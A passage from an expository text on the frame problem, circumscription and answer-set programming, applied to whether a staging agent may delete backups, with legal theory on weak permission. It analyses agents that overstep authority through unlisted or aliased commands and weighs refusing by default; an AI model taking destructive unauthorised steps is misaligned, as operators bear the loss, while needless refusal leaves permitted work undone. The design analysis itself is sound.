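The exception occurs later in the intended model than in the unintended one, so one repair is to prefer models whose abnormalities occur as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott call such models chronologically minimal, a term they borrow from Yoav Shoham. The agent would first assume that nothing unusual happens during the wait, then accept the exception at the deletion because by then it is unavoidable.

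Hanks and McDermott found no way to express this preference in the published versions of circumscription, including the prioritized one. They noted that Lifschitz had drafted a version that could express it by minimizing a predicate one point at a time in a stated order. For a plan with a known number of steps, a designer could also give each step its own abnormality predicate and give the predicates for earlier steps higher priority.

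*The Logic of Persistence*, by Kautz, defines a similar order on models and a matching circumscription formula. Kautz calls a fact "clipped" when it stops being true. One model is at least as good as another if each of its clippings also occurs in the other model or comes after a clipping that only the other model has. The formula gives the right answer for the gun, but Kautz found a case that it gets wrong. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and later learns that it is gone. The formula implies that the car stayed there until the last possible moment before he found out, although someone could have stolen it five minutes after he left it.

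An agent that finds its backup missing at noon would make the same mistake. It would conclude that the backup was there until just before it looked, and that a job at 3 a.m. therefore had a backup to read. If the agent put that in an incident report, the operator might trust data that the job never restored.

Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, discuss another counterexample, adapted from one of Kautz's. Someone fires a gun at Fred and then waits, after which Fred is dead. Nobody has stated whether the gun was loaded. Most people would infer that it was and that the shot killed him. But preferring later abnormalities selects the model in which Fred dies for no reason during the wait. Preferring earlier abnormalities puts the death at the shot but still doesn't imply that the gun was loaded.

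The preference also assumes that facts last forever unless something ends them. Hanks and McDermott remarked that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. Many backup systems delete old copies after a fixed period, so an agent's axioms would need to include that period.

### Minimizing causes

A second group of repairs adds causation to the axioms. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, explicitly described the causal connections between actions and changes, which let him handle the shooting problem with simple forms of circumscription. In this approach, no fact changes without a cause, and the reasoner minimizes the set of causal connections.

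For the staging agent, the designer would state that deleting the original causes it to disappear if a backup exists. That connection is an axiom, so it is present in every model, even one in which the deletion fails. A model in which the backup vanishes needs an additional connection between waiting and losing backups, so it has strictly more causal connections than the intended model, and minimization excludes it. Baker and Ginsberg note that this approach also solves the case of Fred's death, because a loaded gun explains his death without any new causal connection.

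The drawback is that someone has to supply the causes. Baker and Ginsberg object that it is generally impossible to list them all, since many effects follow indirectly from other facts. This is the ramification problem. As an example, they add to the shooting story the fact that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. Shooting causes him to stop being alive, so it should also cause him to be dead, but this doesn't follow because in another minimal model loading the gun causes his death. In 1989 they considered none of the proposed remedies completely satisfactory.

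Hanks and McDermott also objected to the approach in principle. Non-monotonic logic was attractive because a designer could write down an intuitive default such as "facts tend to persist". A designer who must first write a theory of causation loses much of that convenience.

### Letting the result of an action vary

Andrew Baker kept the persistence axiom but changed what could vary between the models being compared. In his method, set out in *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, the facts that hold in each situation stay constant, while the situation that an action leads to may vary. An extra axiom guarantees that every consistent combination of facts occurs in some situation.

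In the backup example, that axiom guarantees a situation in which both copies exist, whether or not the agent ever reaches it. Deleting the original in that situation is abnormal in every model, so changing where the wait leads no longer removes this abnormality. A model in which the wait leads to a situation without the backup has all the abnormalities of the intended model plus ab(Backup, wait, S1), so it is not minimal.

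Baker and Ginsberg reached the same result by attaching abnormalities to combinations of facts instead of to situations with a history. Whether waiting is abnormal when both copies are present then doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Their version also implies that the gun that killed Fred was loaded.

Both versions need someone to specify which combinations of facts are possible. This is easy for simple stories, but in general Baker's axiom itself requires a circumscription, which produces a third-order formula. Baker and Ginsberg point out that varying the result function also conflicts with the usual assumption that different names refer to different things. Their version avoids this conflict but requires a complete description of each state, which they call a fairly restrictive condition.

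Baker's choice of what to vary can still give the wrong answer when facts constrain each other. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Lifschitz in which a light is on exactly when two switches are both up or both down. Switch a is up, switch b is down, and someone flips a. The light should come on, but the constraint is also satisfied if b moves up by itself and the light stays off. The first outcome changes a and the light, and the second changes a and b. Neither set of changes contains the other, so Baker's method keeps both outcomes.

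Suppose a status flag reads "matching" exactly when two tables have the same structure, as they now do. The agent changes the structure of the first. Then either the flag changes or the second table's structure changes to match, and minimization allows either outcome. The agent therefore can't conclude that writing to one table left the other alone, which was the original worry. One remedy is to apply persistence only to basic facts, such as the positions of switches and the structure of tables, and to derive lights and flags from them, but the designer then has to decide which facts are basic.

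Actions whose outcomes are not fully specified cause a different error. Suppose two replicas hold the old data, and a synchronization command overwrites at least one. Overwriting both creates a strictly larger set of abnormalities than overwriting one, so Baker's method rules out overwriting both, just as circumscribing "A or B is a block" rules out that both are blocks. The agent would conclude that one old copy survives, which the command's description doesn't guarantee, and might rely on that copy for recovery.

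### Successor-state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, removed minimization from the agent's reasoning altogether. For each fact, the designer writes one axiom giving the exact conditions under which it is true after an action. Two such axioms cover the backup example:

- Holds(Backup, result(a, s)) ↔ a = take_backup ∨ (Holds(Backup, s) ∧ a ≠ delete_backup)
- Holds(Original, result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(Original, s) ∧ ¬(a = delete_original ∧ Holds(Backup, s))

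By the first axiom, a backup exists after an action if the action was taking one, or if one already existed and the action didn't delete it. Waiting doesn't delete the backup taken in the first step, so it still exists in S2. The second axiom then implies that the deletion succeeds and the original is gone in S3. Using only ordinary logic, the agent can answer any question about a later situation by replacing it with an equivalent question about the situation one step earlier, until only facts about S0 remain.

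The method is also compact. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note that the number of axioms it needs grows with the number of facts, whereas the number of explicit frame axioms grows with the number of facts times the number of actions.

Reiter describes this in his subtitle as a simple solution "(sometimes)". Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues explain that it assumes complete information about what can change each fact. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* uses a related method and gives the example of a robot that holds an object until it puts the object down. If the robot could also drop things, the axiom would need another entry. The double arrow in Reiter's axioms likewise means that the list of causes is complete, so the designer has in effect made the closed-world assumption about causes in advance.

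If that assumption is wrong, the agent is worse off than with a default. Suppose the nightly job removes backups, but nobody listed it as a cause. The agent deduces that the backup exists in S2. When it looks and finds no backup, the observation contradicts its axioms. Under McCarthy's persistence axiom, the same observation would only have shown that the wait was abnormal, and the agent could have withdrawn its earlier conclusion and continued reasoning.

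### Choosing a repair

According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, researchers now largely accept that it is better to exclude changes that no action caused than to minimize change. Hanks and McDermott had argued more broadly that circumscription was supposed to be a simple, general rule for minimizing predicates in the right way, but the first repairs required a special ordering or axiom for each kind of problem. Whoever chose the axiom already knew which conclusions were wanted and chose it to fit them. In their words, "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around."

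The objection is strongest against an ordering that someone adopts just to get the gun story right. It is weaker against Reiter's axioms, which give answers for any sequence of commands, including ones the designer never considered. But the designer still had to know what can remove a backup, and an agent reading a task description doesn't know that unless someone tells it.

Readers of the shooting story know that guns don't unload themselves, so Hanks and McDermott could tell that the second model was unintended. But an operator who left out the effects of a nightly job may have had no particular outcome in mind, so the model with the fewest exceptions isn't reliable evidence of what the operator meant, even for a three-step plan that the operator has fully permitted. The agent can often find out whether the backup still exists by listing the backups just before it deletes anything. If the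 backup is there, adding that fact to the original axioms rules out the model in which it vanished, and the agent needs none of the repairs.

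## Computing the reading and finding actions the vocabulary omits

The staging examples so far have few enough models to compare by hand. An agent with 300 commands needs a program to compare the models, and that program needs a list of actions to consider. It gives no answer about an action missing from the list, however good its algorithm is.

### Searching a finite list of actions

A solver normally starts by grounding the axioms, which means replacing each general statement with one copy for every named action. With six actions, the default that staging actions are permitted becomes six statements, one of which concerns only `run_tests`. The solver then only has to set simple claims, such as ab2(`run_tests`), to true or false.

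Under the three permission defaults, the solver must settle whether each action is permitted and whether it is ab1, ab2 or ab3. These four claims give 16 combinations for one action and about 16.8 million for six. If the axioms don't include a goal, the solver can treat the actions separately, by Grosof's result on defaults that each concern one thing at a time. It then checks only 96 combinations for six actions, or 4,800 for 300 commands.

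After finding a model, the solver must check that no comparable model is smaller. Brewka and colleagues describe a test that needs only one model at a time. A model is minimal exactly when each of its exceptions follows, in ordinary logic, from the axioms, the fixed facts and the absence of every exception the model lacks. For example, a model of the unranked defaults may have `run_tests` permitted and only ab1. Because `run_tests` is in staging and not ab2, it must be permitted, and a permitted action must be ab1. The exception therefore follows, and the model passes the test. If `run_tests` were both ab1 and ab2, neither exception would follow, and the model would fail.

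Asking the solver for the model with the fewest exceptions can miss minimal models when a predicate is fixed, as *Computing Circumscriptive Databases by Integer Programming* shows. In the paper's example, a bird flies unless it is abnormal, and whether it flies is fixed. There are two minimal models, one with a normal bird that flies and one with an abnormal bird that doesn't, but minimizing the number of exceptions finds only the first.

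The same error would undo the safeguard for the backup. Earlier, fixing Destructive under the default-permit axiom left `delete_backup` undecided until someone recorded whether it destroys data. The action is an exception only if it does, so a solver that counts exceptions returns only the model in which deletion is harmless and permitted. Replacing the fixed predicate with a minimized pair, Destructive and its negation, doesn't help such a solver, because every action adds exactly one to the total whether or not it is destructive.

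### An answer-set program for the staging default

Answer set programming is a common way to run this kind of reasoning. A programmer writes rules, and a solver finds the sets of claims that the rules support. The following program contains the staging default and an exception for destructive actions:

```
in_staging(read_staging).
in_staging(write_staging).
in_staging(run_tests).
in_staging(delete_backup).
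destructive(delete_backup).

permitted(X) :- in_staging(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X) :- destructive(X).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `not ab2(X)` holds when the answer set does not contain `ab2(X)`. To check a proposed answer set, we remove every grounded rule with a `not` condition that is false in the proposal, drop the `not` conditions from the remaining rules, and derive everything we can from them. The proposal is an answer set if the derived claims are exactly the claims it contains.

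Suppose a candidate answer set contains the listed facts, the exception ab2 for `delete_backup`, and permissions for the other three staging actions. We remove the rule that would permit the deletion and drop the `not` condition from the rules for the other three actions. We can then derive the three permissions, and the exception follows from the fact that deletion is destructive. This candidate is the program's only answer set.

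Rules in these programs work in one direction, unlike the axioms of circumscription. If the operator forbids `run_tests`, circumscription makes that action an exception to the staging default. The program above would still derive that the action is permitted, which contradicts the ban and leaves the program with no consistent answer set. The programmer has to add a rule that a forbidden action is ab2.

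The program also treats every missing fact as false. If nobody records that `delete_backup` is destructive, the agent may run it, just as when Destructive was allowed to vary. In an example of McCarthy's, a school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. A driver who crosses because nobody has reported a train is using the wrong condition. The driver has to know that there is no train. Answer-set programs express this stronger condition with a minus sign:

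```
permitted(X) :- in_staging(X), -destructive(X).
```

If this rule replaces the two rules in the first program, the agent may run the tests only after someone records that they destroy nothing. If someone forgets to record a fact, the agent has to wait or ask the operator, but the omission cannot cause it to destroy the backup.

### Reducing circumscription to first-order logic

Sometimes a designer can replace the minimization with an ordinary first-order sentence. *Computing Circumscription Revisited* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 1997) presents DLS, an algorithm that takes a second-order formula and either returns an equivalent first-order one or reports failure.

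Suppose the only axioms are that `read_staging` and `write_staging` are permitted, and we minimize Permitted. Circumscription rules out a model if some smaller set p of actions would also satisfy the axioms. Any such p has to contain the two named actions. It also has to lie within Permitted and leave something out, which only gets easier as p shrinks. If any p works, then the set containing just the two named actions works too, so we can substitute that set and stop talking about p. What remains is this:

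∀x (Permitted(x) ↔ x = read_staging ∨ x = write_staging)

DLS relies on a general form of this substitution, which Ackermann proved in 1934. The algorithm always succeeds on theories whose predicates each describe one thing at a time, as the permission defaults do. It isn't guaranteed to succeed on the persistence axioms, because they relate facts, events and situations. When DLS fails, a first-order equivalent may still exist. The output can be exponentially longer than the input, although Doherty and colleagues consider this rare in practice.

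A first-order result is also easier to review. In one of their examples, somebody gave no gift on a friend's birthday, and people normally do give one. When the algorithm minimizes abnormality, its output implies that exactly one such pair of friends exists. A reviewer reading that output can see that it goes beyond what anyone reported. If an incident log recorded that at least one command had failed, the same policy could lead an agent to conclude that exactly one had.

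### The cost of minimality

For propositional theories, including grounded ones, deciding whether a conclusion holds in every minimal model is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, the problem has one hard search inside another. To refute the conclusion, a solver must find a model in which it fails and then show that no other model is smaller. Ordinary propositional inference needs only the first search. *Characterising equilibrium logic and nested logic programs* (2009) expresses both searches as one quantified Boolean formula, a propositional formula that may also contain the quantifiers "for some truth value" and "for every truth value".

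The permission defaults avoid this worst case because the solver can treat each action separately. Planning is more likely to run into it because a solver that compares plans has to consider combinations of actions.

With infinitely many things to consider, there may be no minimal model. Suppose the operator writes that a cleanup job becomes permitted on some day and stays permitted on every later day, and that the days never end. Whichever day permission starts, starting it a day later gives a smaller set of permitted days. No model is minimal, so the circumscribed theory is contradictory and implies both that the agent may run the job today and that it may not.

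According to Brewka and colleagues, circumscription cannot introduce a contradiction if the axioms are consistent and make no existence claims, and no functions vary. Here the phrase "on some day" is an existence claim. If the operator names the first day instead, the conditions hold, and the job is permitted from that day on.

### Undecidability in a very small logic

Grounding requires a known list of objects, but some rules, such as "every table has some backup", introduce objects that aren't on the list. Di Stefano, Manière and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Model Reasoning in Description Logics*, studied such rules in EL, a description logic that has "and" and "some" but no "or" or "not". In ordinary logic, computers can answer the basic questions about EL theories quickly.

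They asked whether a class, such as "table without a tested backup", has a member in at least one minimal model. They proved that this is undecidable in EL, so no program can answer every such question correctly and always finish. They used the simplest possible policy, which minimized every predicate without fixing or varying any.

The proof encodes the problem of deciding, given a set of colored tiles and a border color, whether the tiles can fill some finite rectangle. No program can solve this problem in general. EL can express it because "some" leaves a choice open. If every table has some backup, the backup can be an object already mentioned or a new one. Minimality then requires checking that no other combination of choices gives a smaller model, which provides the "for every" that EL lacks.

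Decidability returns if the rules are strongly or weakly acyclic. Both tests use a graph with an arrow from each predicate in a rule's condition to each predicate in its conclusion. A set of rules is strongly acyclic if this graph has no loop, and weakly acyclic if no loop contains an arrow that can introduce a new object. Both tests also require that no arrow starts from a condition that everything meets.

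For example, "every backup has some log" and "every log has some backup" form a forbidden loop. A designer can break it by naming one archive that holds all the logs. The problem is then decidable, but solving it can still take exponential time or worse. For weakly acyclic rules, Di Stefano and colleagues showed that if any minimal model contains a member of the class, a minimal model of at most exponential size does too. A program can therefore stop searching at that size.

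This limits what a designer can expect from rules about open-ended collections of files, accounts or processes, but it doesn't affect an agent whose actions and objects are all on a finite list.

Their hardness proofs also assume that different names refer to different objects. Without this assumption the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because a single object can have all the names. But an agent needs the assumption, since a reading in which every command might be the same command would be useless to it.

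### Unique names and domain closure

Under the unique names assumption, different names refer to different things. In the first-order result above, an action is permitted exactly when it is `read_staging` or `write_staging`. It does not follow that `delete_backup` is forbidden, because `delete_backup` might be another name for `write_staging`. Circumscription cannot rule that out, because it holds fixed what the names refer to. For the same reason, Doherty and colleagues had to state that their two blocks were different. Stating this for every pair of actions takes 15 statements for six actions and 44,850 for 300, so answer-set solvers build the assumption in.

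The assumption fails in real systems when two commands do the same thing. Suppose the operator forbids `delete_backup`, but the storage tool also has `purge_snapshot`, which deletes the same file. Under a default-permit reading, the solver treats `purge_snapshot` as a different action that nobody has forbidden, and permits it.

Domain closure is the further assumption that the named things are all there are. For the original five staging actions, the axiom is a single sentence that every action is one of the five. Minimizing Permitted cannot establish this, because circumscription compares only models that contain the same objects, so it can reduce which actions are permitted but not which actions exist.

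Without domain closure, a first-order theory can have models with actions that nobody named. A default-deny sentence forbids them all and a default-permit sentence allows them all, but the agent cannot look one up without a name for it. Grounding builds domain closure in, so a grounded theory contains no statements about unlisted actions. An answer-set programmer can turn missing permissions into refusals with this rule:

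```
-permitted(X) :- action(X), not permitted(X).
```

The rule covers only what someone has listed under `action`. If an engineer installs `restore_snapshot` and nobody adds it to the list, the solver derives neither that it is permitted nor that it is forbidden. The agent can then run the new command if the program that receives the solver's output blocks only actions the solver has derived to be forbidden.

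A separate gate can close this hole by checking each request against the list of known actions before it reaches the solver, and blocking any request for an action not on the list.

A system can block an agent's actions when its own software fails and still allow actions that its rules leave out. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes an engine that blocks an agent's actions if the engine itself hits an error. But the paper's rules for a medical agent include one named `default_allow`, which let 219 events through.

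### One tool, many actions

Even a gate checks only names. Suppose the staging agent also has `run_shell`, a tool that executes any line of text as a command, whether it runs the tests or deletes the backup. If the language has a single name for all these commands, the solver must permit all of them or none. The gate doesn't help, because `run_shell` is on the list.

Minimization cannot separate actions that the language represents as one object. A designer has to divide them first, for example by replacing the shell with one tool for each operation. The designer can also represent the command text as part of the action and have a program classify it, but this is less reliable because a harmless-looking line can start a script that deletes files. A call to `run_tests` also looks harmless, but it can delete files if the test suite resets the storage before it starts.

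How finely to divide actions depends on the rules. A name is precise enough if each fact the rules use is the same for everything the agent can do under that name. If the rules depend only on whether an action is in staging and whether it is destructive, one name can cover a hundred different read commands. If someone later adds a rule about personal data, that name may have to be split.

Mondl and colleagues report an experiment by Hong and colleagues in which narrower tools made agents safer but left most of the risk. The agents handled electronic medical records. When they could send raw web requests, 39 percent of runs on ordinary tasks were unsafe under 23 hand-written rules. When they had a separate tool for each kind of request, and no other safeguard, 23 percent were unsafe. On tasks designed to provoke violations, the figure fell from 78 to 62 percent.

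### Language models as translators

Someone has to turn a written task description into axioms, list the actions and record what each one does. Language models can do much of this, and recent studies mostly test the translation into axioms. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) reports that earlier work disagreed about how well models translate English into first-order logic. In its own tests, conversational models did well on single sentences.

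*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating informal goals, written by video game testers, into PDDL, a language for planning software. All six were correct more than 92 percent of the time, and the best reached 96 percent. The remaining errors came from ambiguous wording and from limits in how the game was represented in PDDL. A better translator cannot remove the second kind of error, because a goal has no correct translation when the representation lacks a word it needs.

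Whole policies are harder. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had a language model turn written policies into answer-set programs. For each case, a second model extracted the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver applied the rules. On airline baggage fees, three of the four extraction models got 94 to 100 percent of cases right, and the smallest got 61 percent. Models that read the policy in their prompt got at most 38 percent. On income tax, the method got only 31 percent right with every extraction model, so the errors probably come from the translated rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs don't cover the whole policy.

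In 94 of the 300 baggage cases, the rules had two or three answer sets because the policy didn't settle which bag was free. The researchers had the solver choose the cheapest one, which is sensible for a baggage fee. For the staging agent, a similar rule could select deleting the backup over filing a ticket, so a designer needs to know when and how the solver breaks ties.

On workplace conduct policies, however, the method scored between 93 and 97 percent, about the same as simply prompting the model. These rules were short, and the hard part was judging whether a situation fell under them. The same may be true of "destructive actions are not permitted", where the logic is trivial and applying the rule depends on recognizing which actions are destructive.

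A complete translation can also be unusable. Mondl and colleagues automatically translated an 88-rule medical policy and replayed recorded agent runs against the resulting rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked at least 94 percent of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Two of the most common reasons were that the agent had not restated the patient's identity and that it had not obtained confirmation. The agents had completed these runs without the new rules in force, so they had no chance to adapt. The figures therefore show that the rules apply widely, but not whether an agent could work under them.

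*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes two criteria for a policy translated into rules. The first is coverage, which means that every relevant requirement in the text appears in the rules. The method checks this by numbering the requirements and matching them with rules. The second is faithfulness, which means that a requirement justifies every rule. To check this, a model translates each rule back into English without seeing the original text, and the method compares the translation with the original.

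Both checks compare the rules with the text, so neither can find an action that the text omits. A translation of the staging description could pass both without mentioning `restore_snapshot`. To find such actions, a designer has to compare the vocabulary with the system itself, for instance with the tools' interface definitions and logs of what past agents ran. A designer could also use a language model to suggest what someone might do with `run_shell`. A reviewer can quickly reject a wrong suggestion, but an action's absence from the model's suggestions is no evidence that the action doesn't exist.

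### Writing exception rules that last

Models can also propose the exceptions to a default. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested eleven models on 600 such problems. Each problem gives facts about several worlds of 9 to 12 objects, and a default that some of the objects violate. The model has to write one formula defining "abnormal" that makes the default hold in every world, while marking as few objects as possible as abnormal. The predicates have meaningless names such as P and R, so models can't rely on word meanings. A solver checks each answer exactly.

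The problems treat missing facts in three ways. Applied to an unrecorded fact about whether `delete_backup` is destructive, they would work as follows.

| Treatment | Problems | An exception rule is valid if it works | Applied to `delete_backup` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 195 | when every unlisted fact is false | assume it is not destructive |
| Partial | 243 | for at least one way of filling in the unknown facts | accept the rule if either assumption makes it work |
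| Skeptical | 162 | for every way of filling them in | require the rule to work under both assumptions |

Five models gave valid rules for more than 90 percent of the problems. Their rules marked roughly 1 to 1.5 more objects per world than the solver's lower bound. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the solver could choose exceptions separately for each world, while the models had to use one formula for all of them.

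The rules did worse on fresh worlds, even though Batzoglou had deliberately made the original ones harder. For the same five models, the share of valid rules fell to between 62 and 82 percent, and the surplus rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 objects per world. Under the skeptical treatment, Claude Opus 4.6's share of valid rules fell from 99 to 49 percent.

GPT-5.4 came closest to the lower bound on the original worlds, with a surplus of 0.42, but its formulas were several times longer than most, and only 25 percent of its rules were valid on fresh worlds. Across the models, formulas no longer than the benchmark's reference rule were valid on fresh worlds 85 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for longer ones. The long formulas seem to list special cases that happened to fit the worlds in the prompt.

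Batzoglou ran these tests between January and March 2026, and newer models may do better. But any model that writes exception rules from a handful of examples may produce rules that fit last month's task descriptions and fail on next month's. The harm from an unnecessary exception also depends on the default. An unnecessary exception to "staging actions are permitted" can block a harmless command, whereas one to "actions are not permitted" removes a reason to refuse a harmful command.

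### Tests for a finished reading

A designer can run the following tests before giving a reading to an agent.

- After the solver finds one minimal model, ask it for another. If they disagree about an action, report the action as undecided unless someone has deliberately chosen a way to break the tie.
- Look for actions with identical recorded facts. If an engineer would treat them differently, record another fact that separates them.
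- Delete one safety fact at a time, such as the fact that `delete_backup` is destructive, and run the solver again. The action may become undecided or forbidden, but it should not become permitted.
- Explicitly forbid an action that a default permits. The solver should return an exception, not a contradiction.
- Submit an action name that doesn't exist. The gate should block it, and the log should show that the name was unknown.
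- Search the tools for second names, such as `purge_snapshot` for `delete_backup`, and check that both names get the same answer.
- For each tool that accepts free text, write one harmless request and one harmful one. If the reading cannot tell them apart, divide the tool.
- Have someone who hasn't seen the task description put each rule into plain English, and show the result to the operator.
- Set aside some task descriptions while writing the rules, then compare the reading of each with what its operator wanted. Count wrong refusals and wrong permissions separately.

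## What could justify refusing by default

A reading can pass all these tests and still depend on a default that nobody has defended. Circumscription takes the choice of what to minimize as an input, so a reason to minimize permissions instead of prohibitions has to come from outside the logic. It might come from the conventions people follow when they give instructions, from the way lawyers treat actions that no rule covers, or from computer security.

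### The birdcage

McCarthy lists seven uses of non-monotonic reasoning, and the first is as a convention of communication. If a customer hires a builder to make a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even if the builder tells a judge that the customer never said the bird could fly. But if the bird is a penguin and the customer complains that the builder wasted money on a top, the judge will side with the builder, because a customer whose bird can't fly should say so.

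The convention works even if the customer never thought about tops. Builders and customers both know which fact a customer has to mention, and whoever ignores the convention bears the loss.

McCarthy points out that a cage builder can assume a bird flies unless told otherwise, even if most birds don't. If most customers kept penguins, constantly having to say so would be inefficient, but builders would still make the right cages. Task descriptions work the same way. Suppose an operator wants to allow 40 of an agent's 300 commands. If both sides treat unmentioned commands as refused, the operator has to list 40. If both treat them as permitted, the operator has to list 260. Both lists convey the same wishes, so refusing by default is more concise here, but that doesn't make permitting by default wrong.

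An operator and an agent therefore need a shared expectation about what the operator would have mentioned. McCarthy's list includes reasoning that depends on such an expectation, with the example "If I had an elder brother, I'd know it". People normally know about their brothers, so the inference is sound, but it would be unsound for third cousins.

An agent can reason in a similar way about its operator. The operator's silence about an action is evidence that they don't want it if they would have mentioned wanting it, and evidence that they don't object if they would have mentioned an objection. Each expectation can hold with or without the other, so there are four cases.

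| Would the operator mention wanting it? | Would the operator mention objecting to it? | What the agent can infer from silence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the operator doesn't want it | `delete_backup` |
| no | yes | the operator doesn't object | `run_tests` |
| yes | yes | the operator has no preference | sending hourly progress reports |
| no | no | nothing | a command installed yesterday |

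The examples are guesses about a typical operator, and another operator might differ. Someone whose test suite takes all night might expect an agent to ask before running it. The agent needs evidence about its own operator, or about operators in general, and the task description doesn't contain any.

The last case is probably common, because operators don't know every command an agent has. The birdcage avoids this problem because the customer only has to mention a fact about their own bird. With a staging system, the operator knows how much the backup matters, while the agent may know that `purge_snapshot` deletes it. The operator may therefore not know enough to follow a convention that requires mentioning every unwanted command. A convention that requires mentioning wanted commands is easier to follow, since people usually know more about what they want done than about everything that could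 go wrong. This supports refusing by default, but less strongly for routine steps, which people often leave out because they seem too obvious to mention.

Another of McCarthy's uses of circumscription suggests a defense based on probability. When nobody has usable numbers, a reasoner can by default ignore a very unlikely exception until some fact makes it likely. A designer could have the agent refuse to delete the backup because an operator who says nothing about it almost certainly doesn't want it deleted. If the operator then mentions that the backup has expired, that judgment changes. But the designer can't make the same claim about running the tests, so this defense also has to be made separately for each action.

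If the operator's convention is that unmentioned commands are off limits and the agent's is that they are permitted, the agent will do things the operator thought were excluded. In the opposite case, it will refuse things the operator thought were allowed. The agent has less at stake than the builder, who isn't paid for a cage without a top. If an agent deletes a backup, the operator bears the loss, whichever of them misunderstood.

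An operator could prevent this by starting the description with "Do nothing that is not listed here, except commands that only read data." McCarthy suggests a similar preamble for databases that minimize only some of their predicates. The agent would then have a good reason to refuse an unlisted deletion, but the reason would be the operator's instruction. The opposite convention, "You may do anything not forbidden here," would be just as clear.

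### Weak and strong permission

Under a well-known legal principle, whatever is not prohibited is permitted. Legal theorists call this a closure rule because it gives every action a legal status. The rule seems to count against refusing by default, but that depends on what "permitted" means.

Bulygin (2002), in *El silencio del derecho* ("The Silence of the Law"), gives a test that separates weak permission, where no rule prohibits an action, from strong permission, where a rule permits it. The test is to add a prohibition of the action to the legal system, which creates a contradiction only if the action was strongly permitted. In the staging example, the operator can add a ban on `delete_backup` without contradiction because the description doesn't mention that action, but a ban on `write_staging` would contradict the line that permits it.

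Bulygin was responding to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that the absence of a rule never leaves a gap in the law. Raz accepted that the law can be indeterminate where its terms are vague or its reasons conflict. But he thought a gap due to missing rules was logically impossible. For such a gap to exist, the law would have to lack a conclusive reason for doing something and also lack a conclusive permission not to do it. Raz defined a conclusive permission not to do something as the absence of a conclusive reason for doing it. If R stands for "there is a conclusive legal reason for the action", the gap would require this:

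¬R ∧ ¬(¬R)

This is a contradiction, so there are no such gaps. Raz concluded that the closure rule is true by definition and holds in every legal system.

Bulygin replied that the proof succeeds only because "permitted" has come to mean "not prohibited". The closure rule then amounts to "what is not prohibited is not prohibited", which is true but uninformative. He compared it to learning about the weather from the sentence "It is not true that it is raining if and only if it is not raining." In his view, whether a legal system regulates an action depends on which rules it contains, and logic alone can't settle that.

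Spector (2013), in *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos*, defends Raz by arguing that legal statements are practical claims, whereas Bulygin treats them as descriptions of the norms in a system. On Spector's view, the closure rule is a theorem of the logic of obligation. This defense has some force for a person deciding what to do, since having no reason against an action may be all the permission that person needs. But an agent reading a task description usually needs to know what its operator has decided. Bulygin's distinction fits that question better, because an operator who never considered `delete_backup` has not decided to allow it. Even if Spector is right, the theorem yields permission, so it does not support refusing by default.

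The dispute matters in court. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, discusses Raz's example of someone who claims a right to a service that no law grants. Raz held that the closure rule decides the case against the claimant. Navarro objects that the rule is a tautology and so can't decide a case, and that any duty judges have to rule this way must come from a legal source.

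Criminal law usually has such a source in the principle that nothing is a crime unless a law makes it one. Navarro quotes Arend Soeteman's argument that civil law is different. In a civil dispute, one party's right implies the other's wrong, so a judge has no general reason to refuse compensation just because no rule specifically forbade the harmful act. Some legislators have enacted a closure rule explicitly, as in Article 19 of Argentina's constitution. Navarro sees such rules as an acknowledgment that nobody can take the completeness of a legal system for granted.

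In *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, Verenich calls a legal system closed if it includes the principle that what is not forbidden is permitted, and open if it doesn't. In computer security, by contrast, a closed policy denies whatever nobody has permitted.

If weak permission is only the absence of a rule, someone still has to decide what to do. According to *Varieties of permission and judicial discretion*, Bulygin held that judges have discretion in such cases. An agent that deletes a backup because nobody prohibited that is also using discretion, and it can't claim that the operator authorized the deletion.

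The reasons behind legal closure rules don't transfer well to that decision. The rule in criminal law protects people from punishment for acts they couldn't have known were crimes, which is no reason to let a program delete someone else's data. The law on people who act for others is a closer comparison. As the earlier example of the family's timber land suggested, authority to pursue a goal doesn't extend to every drastic step that would achieve it. Public officials, too, generally need legal authority for what they do, while private citizens may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Legal systems tend to require a grant of authority when someone exercises power over other people's affairs, as an agent with access to an operator's files does. This supports refusing to delete the backup, but the agent may already have authority for an incidental step such as requesting disk space.

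### Permission from conflicting rules

Weak permission becomes harder to compute when rules conflict. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) uses an example involving the rescue ship *Sea Watch 3*. In 2019 the Italian government banned the ship from rescuing migrants in a zone off the Italian coast, but maritime law requires ships to help nearby vessels in distress. Maritime law also requires a ship that is permitted not to help to alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Suppose the ship is close to a migrant boat in distress, and nobody has established whether the ban or the duty to help takes precedence. Whether the ship has to keep clear then depends on whether it counts as permitted not to help.

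The ship must leave if it has permission not to help. Governatori defines an act as weakly permitted when no obligation to do the opposite can be derived. Since the conflict keeps the duty to help from being established, one could conclude that the ship has weak permission not to help and must therefore leave. One could also hold that nothing follows from an unresolved conflict, in which case the ship may stay. An Italian court later ruled that maritime law prevailed in the actual case, although legal scholars disagreed about the right course.

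Governatori proved that three standard ways of interpreting non-monotonic rules don't yield the weak permission:

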